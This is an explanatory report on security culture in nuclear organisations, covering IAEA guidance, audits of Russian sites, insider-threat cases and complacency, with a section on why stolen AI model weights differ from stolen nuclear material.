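# Security culture: how organisations keep staff committed to protecting sensitive technology

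## What security culture is and why locks are not enough

Security culture is the shared beliefs, attitudes and behaviour that help keep an organisation protected from deliberate harm, such as theft, sabotage and leaks. Much of the guidance on it comes from the nuclear industry. In 2005 governments amended the main treaty on protecting nuclear material to include security culture as one of twelve fundamental principles, and the amendment came into force in 2016. Security culture now also matters to companies that develop advanced AI, whose most valuable asset is a file that an employee or an intruder could copy.

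Security depends on how staff use equipment as well as on the equipment itself, as a case from Russia shows. The US Department of Energy paid for vault doors, alarms, cameras and locks at Russian nuclear sites to make it harder to steal material for a bomb. *Security of Russia's Nuclear Material* (2001) describes what auditors found when they toured nine of the sites for the General Accounting Office (GAO), which checks federal programmes for Congress. At one site, the gate to the central storage facility stood open and unattended during the day, which an official said let employees come and go without using the combination locks. At another, the guards did not react when the auditors set off the metal detectors on their way in. At a third, staff kept nuclear material in old containers while some of the heavy new ones, made to be bolted to the floor, stood empty.

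Culture does not explain everything the auditors saw. At one site, the monitors that scan people and vehicles for nuclear material were out of order, which may only mean that nobody could pay for parts. Officials at six of the nine sites told GAO that they would struggle to run the systems without American help. The auditors also judged that the new equipment was, on the whole, reducing the risk of theft. HSToday, a homeland security news site, later reported that, according to US government documents reviewed by GAO, Russian sites had generally become better at maintaining their systems by the time the two countries stopped cooperating in late 2014. But a shortage of money does not explain the open gate, because the site had a lock and staff knew how to use it.

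### Definition and neighbouring terms

The standard definition comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which issues guidance to governments on nuclear security. Its *Nuclear Security Culture* (2008) defines security culture as "the assembly of characteristics, attitudes and behaviour of individuals, organizations and institutions" that serves to "support and enhance nuclear security". The IAEA's *Self-assessment of Nuclear Security Culture in Facilities and Activities* (2017) uses "support, enhance and sustain" and notes that the 2008 version lacked "and sustain". The IAEA's *Enhancing Nuclear Security Culture in Organizations* (2021) keeps the longer form. The added verb applies well to the Russian gate, where the lock enhanced security when a contractor fitted it, but staff then failed to sustain the improvement.

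"Characteristics" could cover almost anything, so the definition does little to help someone recognise a strong culture on a site visit. The World Institute for Nuclear Security (WINS), a Vienna organisation that collects good practice from the industry, gives a more usable picture in its 2016 guide, *Nuclear Security Culture*. Where the culture is strong, staff believe the threats are real, treat security as part of their own job, report anything odd promptly and admit their own mistakes. Where it is weak, they may resent security measures, ignore or get round them, and keep quiet about a colleague's strange behaviour. WINS also quotes General Eugene Habiger, a former commander of US strategic nuclear forces: "Good security is 20% equipment and 80% culture." WINS gives no calculation for these percentages, so they are best read as a slogan.

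Safety culture is an older idea than security culture, and it concerns accidents. The two overlap a good deal, since both depend on people who question what they see, follow procedures and speak up, and the same employees usually belong to both. They differ in the source of the danger. A pipe corrodes regardless of when it is inspected, but a thief can study the guards' routine, find the gate that stands open at midday and change plans when someone closes it. A defence that has worked for years may therefore stop working even though the defender has changed nothing.

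Security culture also differs from safety culture in its need for secrecy. Safety specialists press everyone to share information openly, so that one plant can learn from another's near miss. Security culture, as the IAEA describes it, also requires staff to share sensitive information only with authorised people who need to know it. This makes it harder for plants to learn from each other, because a detailed account of how someone nearly stole material would help thieves as well as other plants. Secrecy also limits outside scrutiny. Because of confidentiality, the IAEA expects most organisations to assess their own security culture, though it acknowledges that staff who assess their own workplace are likely to show some bias.

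Security culture is broader than compliance with written rules. An organisation can have a complete set of rules, and staff who obey them, without anyone asking whether the rules stop a thief. The IAEA describes a range of attitudes, from people who feel responsible for security throughout the organisation, to those who follow the rules whether or not doing so makes anything more secure, to those who do not care, and finally to those who think security is unnecessary or even harmful. The first two groups look alike in an audit but differ when something happens that the rules did not foresee.

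Awareness training is narrower again. It supplies knowledge, but security culture also includes the motive to act on it. The IAEA's definition covers awareness of the risks, motivation to follow procedures and technical proficiency. Another lesson on how to use a combination lock would probably not have got the gate in Russia closed. Organisations tend to report training because they can count it. The IAEA's *Security Culture*, an article on national programmes, reports that around 1,000 of the 2,800 employees at Indonesia's National Nuclear Energy Agency periodically attend events on security culture. That figure does not show whether they behave differently afterwards.

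### Insiders and complacency

An insider is a person with authorised access who could steal, sabotage or leak, or help an outsider to do so, whether knowingly or not. Malicious insiders act from greed, grievance or conviction. Coerced insiders act because someone has a hold over them, such as a debt, a secret or a threat to their family. Careless insiders intend no harm. Security Magazine, a trade publication, gives the examples of an employee who holds a door open for a stranger and a finance worker who gives a password to a caller posing as IT support. Insiders also include contractors and former staff whose access nobody has cancelled.

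Culture matters so much to protection because of insiders. A fence does little to stop someone with a pass, but close coworkers are the people best placed to notice when that person copies files at night or asks about a vault that has nothing to do with their work. According to Bunn and Sagan, in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, insiders carried out or assisted every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known.

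Organisations have nevertheless found the idea hard to accept. The Director of Central Intelligence's *Annual Report to Congress* (2002), reprinted by the Acronym Institute, states that Soviet security measures were designed against external attack, and that it was "virtually unthinkable" that an insider would try to steal a weapon or nuclear material. That belief may have been reasonable inside a police state with closed borders, but it became dangerous when the state collapsed and security arrangements still relied on it.

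Complacency is the untested belief that the threat is minimal and existing measures are sufficient. Confidence alone is not a fault. On 12 September 2001, the day after the attacks on New York and Washington, an official of Rosenergoatom, Russia's nuclear power company, reported that guards at its plants were already working under a "harsh regime" and that further measures were unnecessary. He may have been right, but finding out would have required testing the guards with a mock attack.

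Even a test helps only if someone acts on the result. The Foreign Service Journal (2007) reported complaints from Goloskokov, a former deputy general director of a large nuclear complex in Siberia. He said that mock terrorists usually got through in exercises there, but the guards' tactics did not change. Guards often patrolled with no ammunition in their guns, and the commandant kept the night-vision goggles in his safe so that they would not disappear. This is one insider's account of forces he was criticising, and low pay and corruption were factors as well as attitudes, but it does show that an organisation can have evidence of its own weakness and still not change.

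### Why AI model weights are a different kind of target

An AI model's weights are the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. A developer produces them by training the model, which means repeatedly adjusting the numbers against a huge body of data until the model performs well. Training is very expensive. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites reported costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. The resulting weights are stored in one or more files, which for the largest models of the time totalled terabytes, according to RAND, and would fit on a few ordinary hard drives.

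A copy of the file works as well as the original because it contains the same numbers. A thief who has them avoids the cost of training but still needs computers to run the model and a description of its structure, which an expert might work out from the weights. RAND estimated the running cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that such models process. The thief can also run the model without the restrictions and monitoring that the developer applies to its customers, so a model whose developer blocks requests for help with a cyberattack becomes available to someone who wants that help.

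Unlike copying model weights, stealing uranium leaves something missing. At Mayak, a Russian plutonium producer, the American programme put one-ton interlocking concrete blocks over trenches that held more than 5,000 containers of plutonium. Every container had a bar code and a tamper-resistant seal, so staff could count the containers and check the seals. At other sites, portal monitors could detect radiation from material on its way out. Counting can't reveal a theft of weights, because the owner still has every number afterwards. The defender has to notice the copying while it happens, from access logs or unusual network traffic, which is easier because the files are so large. Recovery is also harder, since police can seize stolen uranium but no one can be sure of having found every copy of a file. According to RAND in 2024, at least one of the most capable models of its day, and arguably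 two, had already leaked irreversibly.

The contrast is imperfect because plants also handle nuclear material in bulk, as powder or liquid, and small losses can fall within the margin of measurement error. Bunn and Sagan note that in the thefts whose circumstances remain unknown, the thief took bulk material and nobody knew it was missing. They infer that insiders were responsible for these thefts too, which is plausible but unproven.

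RAND defines five security levels for protecting AI model weights, based on which attackers a system can probably stop. SL1 should stop amateurs, and SL2 should stop most opportunistic professionals. SL3 should stop criminal syndicates and insiders, and SL4 should stop most standard operations by leading state agencies. SL5 should stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The levels are based on rough expert judgement, largely from interviews with 32 people in government, AI companies and the security industry.

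### The causal chain, and why it is hard to test

The case for investing in security culture is that staff and managers who believe a capable adversary could target their own organisation will watch more closely, follow the rules when no one is checking, and agree to spend money on protection, and that these changes will reduce losses. The IAEA stated the first step in 2008, when it wrote that beliefs and attitudes "become causal factors in behaviour". Its 2021 guidance covers much of the rest of the argument: a better understanding of threats, commitment "beyond compliance with job requirements", appropriate resources, and staff who are less likely to commit a malicious act themselves.

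Each link could fail on its own. People may believe in a threat but feel powerless to prevent it. They may comply with rules that do not hinder a competent thief, or spend heavily on the wrong protections. Causation may also run the other way. A theft tends to convince staff that the threat is real, so strong beliefs may simply reflect a recent loss. Or a third factor, such as competent, well-funded management, may produce both the good attitudes and the good record.

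The guidance does not settle any of this. IAEA member states agree its text by consensus, based on their practical experience, and its wording is cautious. The IAEA writes that staff at sites with a strong culture "might be more vigilant" and might have fewer inspection findings, but this claim does not cover thefts. The IAEA also cites studies that found weak safety or security culture among the main root causes of radiation and nuclear accidents. But accidents involve no adversary, and investigators who already know that a plant failed can usually find bad attitudes there easily.

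Better evidence is hard to get, mainly because serious incidents are rare. *Tackling the Insider Threat*, a report for security managers, calls malicious insiders "statistically rare yet potentially devastating", and *Seven Science-Based Commandments for Understanding and Countering Insider Threats* makes the same point about the most damaging attacks. As a hypothetical example, suppose that a site with a weak culture has a 1 per cent chance of a serious theft each year, and that a strong culture halves it. The weak site then has a 90 per cent chance of getting through ten years without a theft, and the strong site 95 per cent, so a decade without one is almost no evidence of which kind of site it is. To detect the difference by the usual standards (a 5 per cent significance level and an 80 per cent chance of finding a real effect), a researcher would need about 4,700 combined years of operation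 from each kind. Russia had 40 sites with nuclear material when GAO visited. If half were weak and half strong, collecting the data would take roughly 235 years.

Secrecy also keeps some incidents out of this small record. US intelligence analysts judged in 2002 that smugglers had taken nuclear material out of Russia undetected, but did not know how much. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-level state computer attacks they knew of had never become public. The record is probably also biased, because vigilant staff catch and report more incidents. A site with a strong security culture can therefore report more incidents than a careless one.

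Successful prevention usually leaves no trace. If a thief looks at a site and gives up, nobody reports it, and an open gate that nobody has exploited leaves the same record as a locked one. Researchers therefore have to study each link in the chain separately, by asking staff what they believe, counting broken rules, staging mock attacks, or reviewing cases in which protection failed.

Even checking whether the equipment works has been difficult. In 1997 the Department of Energy asked Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, one of the US nuclear weapons laboratories, for a way to measure this in Russia. The laboratory produced a scheme covering 30 elements of a security system, from access controls to guard performance, but the department dropped it as too complex and time-consuming. The department still had no systematic measure when the auditors arrived. It later set up joint US and Russian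 visits to monitor the sites, according to GAO. A visiting team can see only whether a gate is shut on the day of the visit, and GAO had already described its own observations as only a snapshot.

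## How nuclear programmes try to build security culture

Nuclear programmes first try to convince staff and managers that a threat is real, then use training, rules, rewards and exercises to turn that belief into habits. Most of the published advice on how to do this comes from the IAEA and WINS.

### From a treaty principle to working guidance

Security culture entered international rules through a review of the main treaty on protecting nuclear material. According to the IAEA, experts who met in June 2000 to discuss whether the treaty needed revising suggested condensing the agency's existing recommendations into a short list of principles. Security culture became Principle F. The IAEA's Board of Governors endorsed the list in September 2001, and governments included it in the treaty's 2005 amendment.

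In a single sentence, Principle F calls on organisations involved in protection to "give due priority to the security culture", including its development and maintenance. It does not define a security culture or specify how much priority is due. The IAEA provided the detail in its 2008 guide, and later published guides on how to measure a culture (2017) and how to improve one (2021). These guides do not bind governments, though most IAEA member states have used the agency's security guidance in their national regulations. Hungary's nuclear regulator, for example, has issued a guideline on security culture whose headings follow the 2008 model. *Revitalizing Nuclear Security in an Era of Uncertainty* (Bunn, Roth and Tobey, 2019) reported that the United States then had no rule requiring operators to run culture programmes.

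Governments are now revising the documents that rank above these guides. The IAEA publishes its security guidance in four tiers: Fundamentals, Recommendations, Implementing Guides (which include the 2008 culture guide) and Technical Guidance. At the end of 2024 member states approved a joint revision of the four top publications, partly to cover cyber security and new technologies better, and experts began meeting early in 2025, according to *Recommendations for the ongoing revision of IAEA NSS 21* (2025) by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit organisation. WNTI's *Chair's report* (2025) summarises a meeting of the responsible committee, held while the revision was under way and attended by 74 participants from 49 countries. NTI (2026) has since urged governments to benchmark the new text against security practice in other industries. The detailed advice on culture is still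 in the lower-tier guides of 2008, 2017 and 2021.

### The model layer by layer

The IAEA's 2008 model takes its structure from Edgar Schein's *Organizational Culture and Leadership*, a widely used book on how organisations work. Schein treated culture as a set of layers, some of which an outsider can see directly and some of which they have to infer. The IAEA's version has 31 characteristics, or 36 if the guiding principles are included.

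| Layer | Number of characteristics | One characteristic | What an assessor could look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs and attitudes | 2 | A credible threat exists | Answers in surveys and interviews |
| Guiding principles | 5 | Learning and improvement | Signs that managers apply the principle consistently |
| Leadership behaviour | 8 | Motivation | Lighter penalties for people who report their own violations |
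| Management systems | 16 | Work environment | Visits by top managers to guard posts, including at night and weekends |
| Personnel behaviour | 5 | Vigilance | Prompt reports of unusual events |

The IAEA holds that an effective security culture is impossible unless staff believe that a credible threat exists, from insiders as well as outsiders, and that nuclear security is important. In its view, people pick up these beliefs from what colleagues do or fail to do, and above all from what top managers say or leave unsaid.

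The five guiding principles are motivation, leadership, commitment and responsibility, professionalism and competence, and learning and improvement. They are so general that almost any well-run company would accept them. In the model, they are meant to connect the beliefs to daily decisions. The IAEA advises managers to explain the principles and show staff that they apply across the whole organisation.

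Leadership behaviour covers setting expectations, using authority, making decisions, overseeing work, involving staff, communicating, improving performance and motivating people. Under the IAEA's indicators, leaders should not use their authority to bypass security, and they should not shorten or skip the decision process. After an error, they should ask what went wrong rather than whom to blame, because the aim is to improve. Staff who report their own violations should face a reduced penalty, to encourage others to report theirs. The IAEA also wants visible sanctions for people who break procedures, so managers have to show that rules have consequences without frightening people into hiding mistakes.

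The 16 management systems are the administrative part, and include a visible policy, clear roles, training, information security, checks on whether staff are trustworthy, drills and self-assessment. Two of the IAEA's requirements affect how disputes over resources are settled. The organisation's written policy should give security high priority, "even overriding operational demands", and senior managers should have the authority to settle conflicts between safety, security and operations. The person in charge of security should have enough authority, autonomy and money to do the job, and should report to the top manager or another suitably senior manager.

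Personnel behaviour consists of professional conduct, personal accountability, adherence to procedures, teamwork and vigilance. Vigilance shows how the layers of the model are meant to work together. Suppose a technician notices a colleague in a storage area where he has no work to do. She is more likely to think it matters if she believes that an insider could steal something, and more likely to act if she regards security as part of her own job. Her managers affect whether she expects thanks or trouble for speaking up. She learns whom to call from training and a reporting procedure. The indicator of vigilance is that staff notice and question unusual events and report them to management as soon as possible.

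An assessor can count those reports and measure how long people took to make them. As with incident records, though, a low count may only mean that nobody was looking. The assessor could test this by sending a person without a badge through the building and counting how many employees challenge him.

Some indicators are also easier than others for an organisation to satisfy without changing. Posting a security policy in every office takes an afternoon, while getting a chief executive to visit a guard post at three in the morning takes some commitment. The IAEA does not rank the characteristics beyond putting the beliefs at the foundation, and it says the list is meant to prompt thought and is neither complete nor suited to every circumstance. The list is best read as a checklist that experienced people agreed on rather than a tested theory of which characteristics prevent theft.

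### What the programmes do

Nuclear programmes usually start by putting someone in charge. In its 2021 guidance, the IAEA suggests that each organisation name a full-time or part-time security culture coordinator who is senior enough to start changes and reports regularly to the head of the organisation. The coordinator assesses the culture, writes an action plan, tracks its progress and keeps reminding staff that the threats are credible. The state may also set up a national group to guide the coordinators. The IAEA recommends that this group include psychologists and sociologists as well as security experts, and that it be independent of the regulator, although the regulator's staff may sit on it.

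Briefings give people the facts behind the first belief. WINS argues that site leaders have no incentive to improve their culture if they do not understand the threats they face, so it wants governments to brief them directly. It also wants regulators to make site directors develop a culture programme jointly with the regulator, sign it and report on its progress. The IAEA says all staff should get a general, non-sensitive account of the threats, with more detail for guards and the people who keep the accounts of nuclear material. It also says scientists and engineers should have a chance to discuss the reasons behind the rules, on the theory that they will then see how their own work contributes to security.

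The IAEA gives an invented example of what security culture is supposed to achieve. An information technology manager plans to install terminals around a plant to process sensitive inventory data and connect them to the main computer. He calls the head of security first, and they agree to put the terminals on a separate, encrypted network. No rule in the example requires him to call. If he hadn't, sensitive data might have ended up on a machine without adequate protection, and it might have taken years for anyone to notice.

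Under the 2008 guidance, staff should be able to raise concerns with their supervisor, senior managers or the regulator. WINS warns that a mid-level manager can create a sub-culture quite different from the one senior managers want. If staff could report concerns only to that manager, senior managers would not hear about it.

Rewards range from certificates and letters of recognition to a section on security in the annual appraisal. The IAEA also recommends suggestion schemes in which the coordinator evaluates each idea and replies to the person who sent it. It cautions organisations to check their existing rewards, because a bonus scheme that puts productivity above security works against the programme. Some measures address the causes of insider threats. An employee assistance scheme can offer counselling, loans, childcare or addiction treatment to relieve pressures that might lead someone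 to do harm or leave them open to coercion.

Exercises test whether these measures work in practice. The IAEA advises organisations to check periodically that staff are alert, especially on night shifts and at weekends, and to give special attention to equipment that is normally switched off. The hardest exercise is a performance test, a realistic trial in which mock adversaries try to defeat the security system. American nuclear plants undergo such tests, but in early 2019 the US regulator was considering reducing them. According to Bunn and colleagues, it would run one scenario at each plant every three years, instead of the three it had run a few years earlier, and observe a second organised by the plant.

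The sample action plan in the 2021 guidance shows how modest a programme can be. It includes a five-day course for managers, five posters and a two-hour module for all staff. It also lists some familiar obstacles. If managers can't spare five days, the course might have to run one day a week, and if the graphics department is too busy to make the posters, the coordinator may have to use the office printer. The expected results are that managers "will acquire tools to improve skills" and that the posters will remind people that security is important. These mostly describe the activities rather than any change in behaviour, so an organisation could complete the whole plan without learning whether staff do anything differently, such as locking doors more often. The attendance figures from BATAN, Indonesia's National Nuclear Energy Agency, don't show this either. The IAEA does tell coordinators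 to check afterwards whether each activity achieved its expected results, but that is of little use when the expected result is only that a poster will remind people that security is important.

The IAEA expects such programmes to stall. Its 2021 guidance describes three stages of development. In the first, people treat security as a set of outside rules. In the second, the organisation adopts security as a goal of its own. In the third, it keeps looking for ways to improve. Organisations often plateau in the second stage, where managers respond to each mistake with more controls and retraining, and cannot understand why results have stopped improving. The IAEA says organisations can move past this by looking for root causes, planning for problems before they occur and listening to suggestions from staff. This description is plausible, but the guidance contains no data on how many organisations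 have reached the third stage or whether they suffered fewer losses.

### The argument that ignorance causes complacency

Most of these measures assume that people will believe in the threat once someone explains it. Bunn, Nickolas Roth and William Tobey make the most developed case for that assumption in *Combating Complacency about Nuclear Terrorism* (2019). They call complacency the fundamental barrier to stronger nuclear security and attribute it mainly to three kinds of ignorance: about past incidents, about weaknesses in existing security systems, and about what thieves elsewhere have shown they can do. They also argue that belief in the threat is only half of what is needed, because people act when they think the danger affects their own country's interests and that their own actions can significantly reduce it. Frightening people without giving them anything to do might therefore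 fail.

Bunn and colleagues report that even senior US officials who worked on nuclear terrorism did not know that al Qaeda had tested conventional explosives in the Afghan desert for a bomb programme. They also describe a 2003 Russian court case in which a businessman had been offering $750,000 for stolen weapon-grade plutonium, about a century's pay for an average Russian at the time. They have rarely met a nuclear security manager, in Russia or elsewhere, who had heard of the case. But the headlines of the two reports they cite describe the sellers as con artists and the goods as mercury. The case is good evidence that a buyer existed but much weaker evidence that anyone could supply him.

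In a 2012 survey that Bunn helped to conduct, nuclear security experts in most of the countries holding plutonium or highly enriched uranium named incidents as the most important reason for recent improvements. This only partly supports the argument, because an incident at home also brings inquiries, political embarrassment and new money, while a report of an incident elsewhere provides only information. The survey therefore cannot show that information alone would have been enough to prompt the improvements.

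Better briefings would not remove every cause of complacency. The same paper mentions several others: the end of the nuclear security summits that brought heads of government together from 2010 to 2016, the defeat of the Islamic State's territorial caliphate, and competition for attention from North Korea, Iran and arms control. A minister who understands the threat may still decide that something else is more urgent.

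They propose four remedies.

1. Expose the threat. The US government, and others if they wish, should write detailed reports on terrorist efforts, real thefts and common weaknesses. There should be several versions, from a highly classified one for the government's own officials to a public one, with updates perhaps every two years.
2. Share incidents. Governments and operators should circulate detailed accounts of what went wrong and how to prevent it.
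3. Test realistically. Few things persuade a manager as well as watching mock adversaries defeat the system he thought was sound.
4. Hold intelligence dialogues. Governments usually rely on their own intelligence agencies to tell them about threats, so those agencies are the people to convince.

The fourth has reportedly worked at least once. Officials at a foreign intelligence agency insisted that terrorists could not make a nuclear bomb. Their American visitors suggested they ask their own government's weapons experts and offered to return in six months. The later discussion was more productive. The story is hard to check because it comes from a former US official who took part in this kind of work, but it shows a good method, which is to send sceptics to a source they already trust.

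Testing seems the strongest of the four because it produces evidence about the manager's own site. A manager briefed on a robbery in Sweden can say that things are different here, but that is harder to argue after a mock thief has walked out with the dummy material. The manager can still ignore the result, as the commanders in Siberia apparently did, but will at least know about the weakness.

### Why nuclear safety shares its lessons and security does not

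The second remedy copies a system that the nuclear industry already uses for accidents. It is run by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American nuclear operators set up after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. When a US plant has a near miss, its operator investigates the root causes and sends the findings to INPO. INPO combines them with reports from other plants, looks for trends and sends lessons back to every operator. It then inspects the plants to see whether they have acted on the lessons, and challenges managers who have not. Operators in other countries share safety experience through the World Association of Nuclear Operators and the IAEA, but in less detail.

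Bunn and colleagues wrote in 2019 that "nothing remotely comparable" existed in nuclear security, nationally or internationally. The nearest thing was the IAEA's Incident and Trafficking Database, to which governments report losses and seizures of radioactive material. A typical entry gives the date, the material and a few other basic facts. Most entries leave out how the incident happened and what would have prevented it, so a plant manager can't learn from the database how to stop a theft.

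Bunn and colleagues accept that secrecy makes it harder for nuclear operators to share security information, but they point out that other industries with determined adversaries manage to do so. Airlines and aviation authorities circulate detailed security information, banks run a centre for sharing information about cyberattacks, and casinos tell each other about cheats even though they compete for customers. They add that operators can safely share a good deal about an incident once they have fixed the weakness that the adversary exploited.

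The details of a faulty alarm stay sensitive after one plant repairs it, because other plants may still have the same alarm. Those plants need the warning, so reports have to go to a limited group of vetted people, with a public version that leaves out the technical detail. The paper proposes something similar, with confidential sharing within each country first and then an edited version for other countries. It leaves open who should run the international part. The IAEA would have the most legitimacy, but it has to satisfy all its members, which may be why its database contains so little. An industry group such as WINS or a small group of willing governments could move faster.

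Little in the later guidance suggests that the gap has closed. In 2016, WINS had already called for a database modelled on INPO's. The IAEA's 2021 guidance says only that states "may have" a programme in which operators report security events to the authorities, who then pass on the lessons. Such a programme is optional and national, and the guidance does not describe inspections to check whether anyone applied the lessons. The US government has shared some lessons from a 2012 break-in at its Y-12 weapons plant. A country could be running a better system confidentially, and outsiders might not know, but on the published evidence the 2019 judgement still looks roughly right.

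### Whether the threat is exaggerated

The case for these programmes depends on the threat being real enough to justify the effort. John Mueller, an American political scientist, and Leonard Weiss, a former US Senate adviser on nuclear proliferation, think that officials and experts have exaggerated the threat. If they are right, some of what Bunn and colleagues call complacency is an accurate view of a small risk.

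In *Atomic Obsession* (2010), Mueller breaks a terrorist nuclear attack into about twenty steps, including obtaining the material, moving it, recruiting skilled people, building a working bomb and delivering it, all without being discovered. The plot fails if any step fails. If each of twenty steps has a one-in-two chance of success, the chance of completing them all is about one in a million, and it falls to about one in 3.5 billion if each step has a one-in-three chance. In *On Fear and Nuclear Terrorism* (2015), Weiss argues that the available data do not justify the fear of nuclear terrorism, and that this fear distracts from the greater danger of nuclear war between states.

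Mueller's multiplication is useful because it makes people say which steps they think are easy, but the result depends heavily on its assumptions. The odds for each step are guesses. If each of the twenty steps had an 80 per cent chance of success, the overall chance would be about 1 per cent, ten thousand times the first figure. The steps are also not independent, since a group competent enough to steal the material and escape is probably better than average at the later steps. And the result applies to one attempt, so the total risk grows with the number of groups that try.

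Bunn and colleagues respond with historical evidence. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, tried to acquire nuclear weapons, and al Qaeda had a nuclear weapons programme that reported to one of its most senior leaders. Governments have seized stolen plutonium or highly enriched uranium in more than 20 publicly documented cases since 1992. Bunn and colleagues also report that none of the seizures involved enough material for a bomb, and that the most recent was nearly eight years before they wrote. They saw no public evidence of a focused effort by the Islamic State, and they judged the overall threat to be somewhat lower than two years before. Their evidence shows that some groups wanted a bomb and that nuclear material has been stolen, but neither their evidence nor Mueller's establishes the probability of nuclear terrorism.

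The disagreement over the probability of an attack matters more for expensive security measures than for cheap ones. Suppose, for illustration, that a nuclear attack on a city would cost $1 trillion. If the chance is one in a thousand each year, the expected loss is $1 billion a year, and an expensive security programme may be good value. If the chance is one in a million, the expected loss is $1 million a year, and the same programme would be very hard to justify on these grounds alone. Closing the gate at the Russian storage site would have cost almost nothing, so it would have been worthwhile on either estimate.

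### Calibrated belief instead of alarm

Nuclear programmes lean towards persuading staff of the danger, though a security culture could in principle rest on an honest estimate of it, even a low one. The official wording allows for a low estimate, because a threat can be credible without being likely. WINS states as a founding belief that credible threats to nuclear materials exist "at all times", a claim that no evidence could count against. The theme of the sample poster campaign is that a credible threat exists. Nearly all of the six topics that Bunn and colleagues list for threat reports in their longer study point towards greater danger. Their shorter brief is more balanced on this point, since it adds an assessment of how difficult terrorists would find the main obstacles.

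If one-sided briefings tell staff every year that an attack could come at any moment, and nothing happens, staff may reasonably conclude that the briefers are exaggerating. They may then discount accurate warnings too. Bunn and colleagues acknowledge that guarding against unlikely threats also wastes money and interferes with the plant's work.

Unusually for a warning about a threat, the longer study proposes a test that could weaken its case as well as strengthen it. A team of intelligence officers would have a couple of years to find someone who can really supply plutonium or highly enriched uranium. If the team succeeded, that would be strong evidence that terrorists might succeed too. If it failed, the study calls that "important (and comforting)" information. The test is imperfect, because an inept team would also find nothing, and agents offering large sums might tempt someone into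 a theft they would not otherwise have committed.

For a single plant, the best tool for calibration is probably the design basis threat, which specifies the numbers, skills, tools and inside help of the adversary that a security system must be able to defeat. Bunn and colleagues recommend that every country with nuclear material or major facilities protect against at least one well-placed insider, a modest group of well-trained and well-armed outsiders who can split into more than one team, and the two working together. Employees only have to accept that the plant must be able to stop such a group, even if they don't expect an attack, and a performance test can show whether it does.

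This kind of belief is also easier to update when adversaries change tactics. When thieves elsewhere start using drones, the authorities can add drones to the stated threat and test the defences again. When a capability turns out to be unrealistic, they can remove it and spend the money on something else. Ordinary insider crime also gives staff a reason to care about security, whatever they think of Mueller's odds of a terrorist bomb. In 2014, an unidentified insider wrecked a turbine at a Belgian reactor, at a cost of $100 million to $200 million.

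## What the records of insider theft and sabotage show

Most public knowledge about insiders comes from cases in which investigators caught someone or found the damage. Bunn and Sagan's finding that insiders had a part in every nuclear theft whose circumstances are known rests on such cases. Their 2014 guide neither lists nor counts the thefts, so readers cannot tell whether there were five or twenty. They infer that insiders were also behind the unexplained thefts, apparently because a stranger would have had to get past fences and guards unnoticed. That argument is good for a well-guarded site but weaker for the Russian sites that GAO visited.

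Even the known cases were often discovered by luck. In 1992 Leonid Smirnov, a trusted chemical engineer with many years at the Luch plant in Podolsk, near Moscow, stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. According to *A New Approach to Insider Threat Mitigation*, a study by Camp and Williams from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, he took small quantities while his colleagues were out of the room. His pay had fallen when the Soviet Union collapsed, he had read about a nuclear theft in a newspaper, and he wanted a new stove and refrigerator. The plant never noticed the loss, and the theft might have stayed unknown if police had not arrested him in a chance encounter over some stolen batteries.

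### The worst practices

Bunn and Sagan's guide describes ten mistakes that organisations make about insiders, with examples from banks, armies, intelligence agencies and bodyguards as well as nuclear plants. Bunn and Sagan chose the examples to illustrate the mistakes, so the examples show that the mistakes happen but not how often.

"A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats" begins with the mistake of believing that insiders are a problem only for other organisations, which it calls "not in my organisation". It suggests that this belief is most common where managers regard their staff as a carefully screened elite and keep praising their loyalty. Its main example is the assassination of Indira Gandhi, the Indian prime minister, in 1984. She received death threats after ordering a crackdown on Sikh separatists, and her security service added guards to stop an attack from outside. Officials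 suggested moving Sikh bodyguards to the outer perimeter, but she refused because she felt she could not claim to be secular while removing people of one faith from her house. Two Sikh guards, one of them her favourite, then shot her.

The case illustrates misplaced trust well, but saving her would have required treating every Sikh guard as a suspect, including the loyal ones. Bunn and Sagan draw the narrower lesson that leaders should not overrule their security staff for political or personal reasons.

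Trusting background checks is a version of the same mistake, because a check covers only the past and people change after they pass it. Researchers at PERSEREC, the US defence department's research centre on personnel security, have studied more than 200 Americans convicted of spying since the Second World War. All but one appear to have taken their government jobs without any intention of spying. Checks may still be useful, because everyone in the study had passed one and nobody knows how many would-be spies the checks turned away.

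No check can identify a person whom criminals will later coerce. In 2004 thieves in Northern Ireland kidnapped the families of two managers at the Northern Bank and forced the managers to open the vault, which held £26 million. Opening the vault required two managers, so the thieves defeated a two-person rule by coercing both. In the 2012 survey of nuclear security experts that Bunn helped to run, nobody rated a group of insiders as a highly credible threat. Yet conspiracies made up about 10 per cent of the insider crimes in one database the guide cites, and in a Sandia study of 23 major heists they were more common than single insiders. Conspiracies were probably more common among the heists because a big heist takes more planning and more people than an ordinary theft.

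Bunn and Sagan also argue that organisations miss even obvious warning signs. In November 2009 Nidal Hasan, a US Army psychiatrist, shot and killed thirteen people at Fort Hood in Texas. In CISAC's *Insider Threats*, the transcript of a 2017 panel at Stanford University, the political scientist Amy Zegart recounts the case. Hasan had defended suicide bombers in front of colleagues for years. Several people reported him, and two called him a ticking time bomb. He had also written to Anwar al-Awlaki, an al Qaeda cleric in Yemen, to ask whether a Muslim soldier who killed his comrades would be a martyr.

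Zegart blames ordinary routines more than individual cowardice. The army was short of psychiatrists and of officers at Hasan's rank, so it kept promoting him. The promotion form left no room for a warning unless the person filling it in wanted to block the promotion. Commanders kept franker notes, but threw them away when an officer moved to a new post. The officer who sent Hasan to Fort Hood told his counterpart there, "You're getting our worst." A defence official on an FBI-led team, who usually investigated fraud, spent four hours searching databases and concluded that the emails were research.

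A campaign urging staff to speak up would have done little about Hasan, because staff had already raised concerns with several managers, who had reasons to pass him on. Such a campaign might have helped with Sharif Mobley, a labourer who worked at five American nuclear power plants between 2002 and 2008. He told fellow union members, "if a holy war comes, look out", and apparently none of them reported it to a manager. He was later arrested in Yemen on suspicion of links to al Qaeda.

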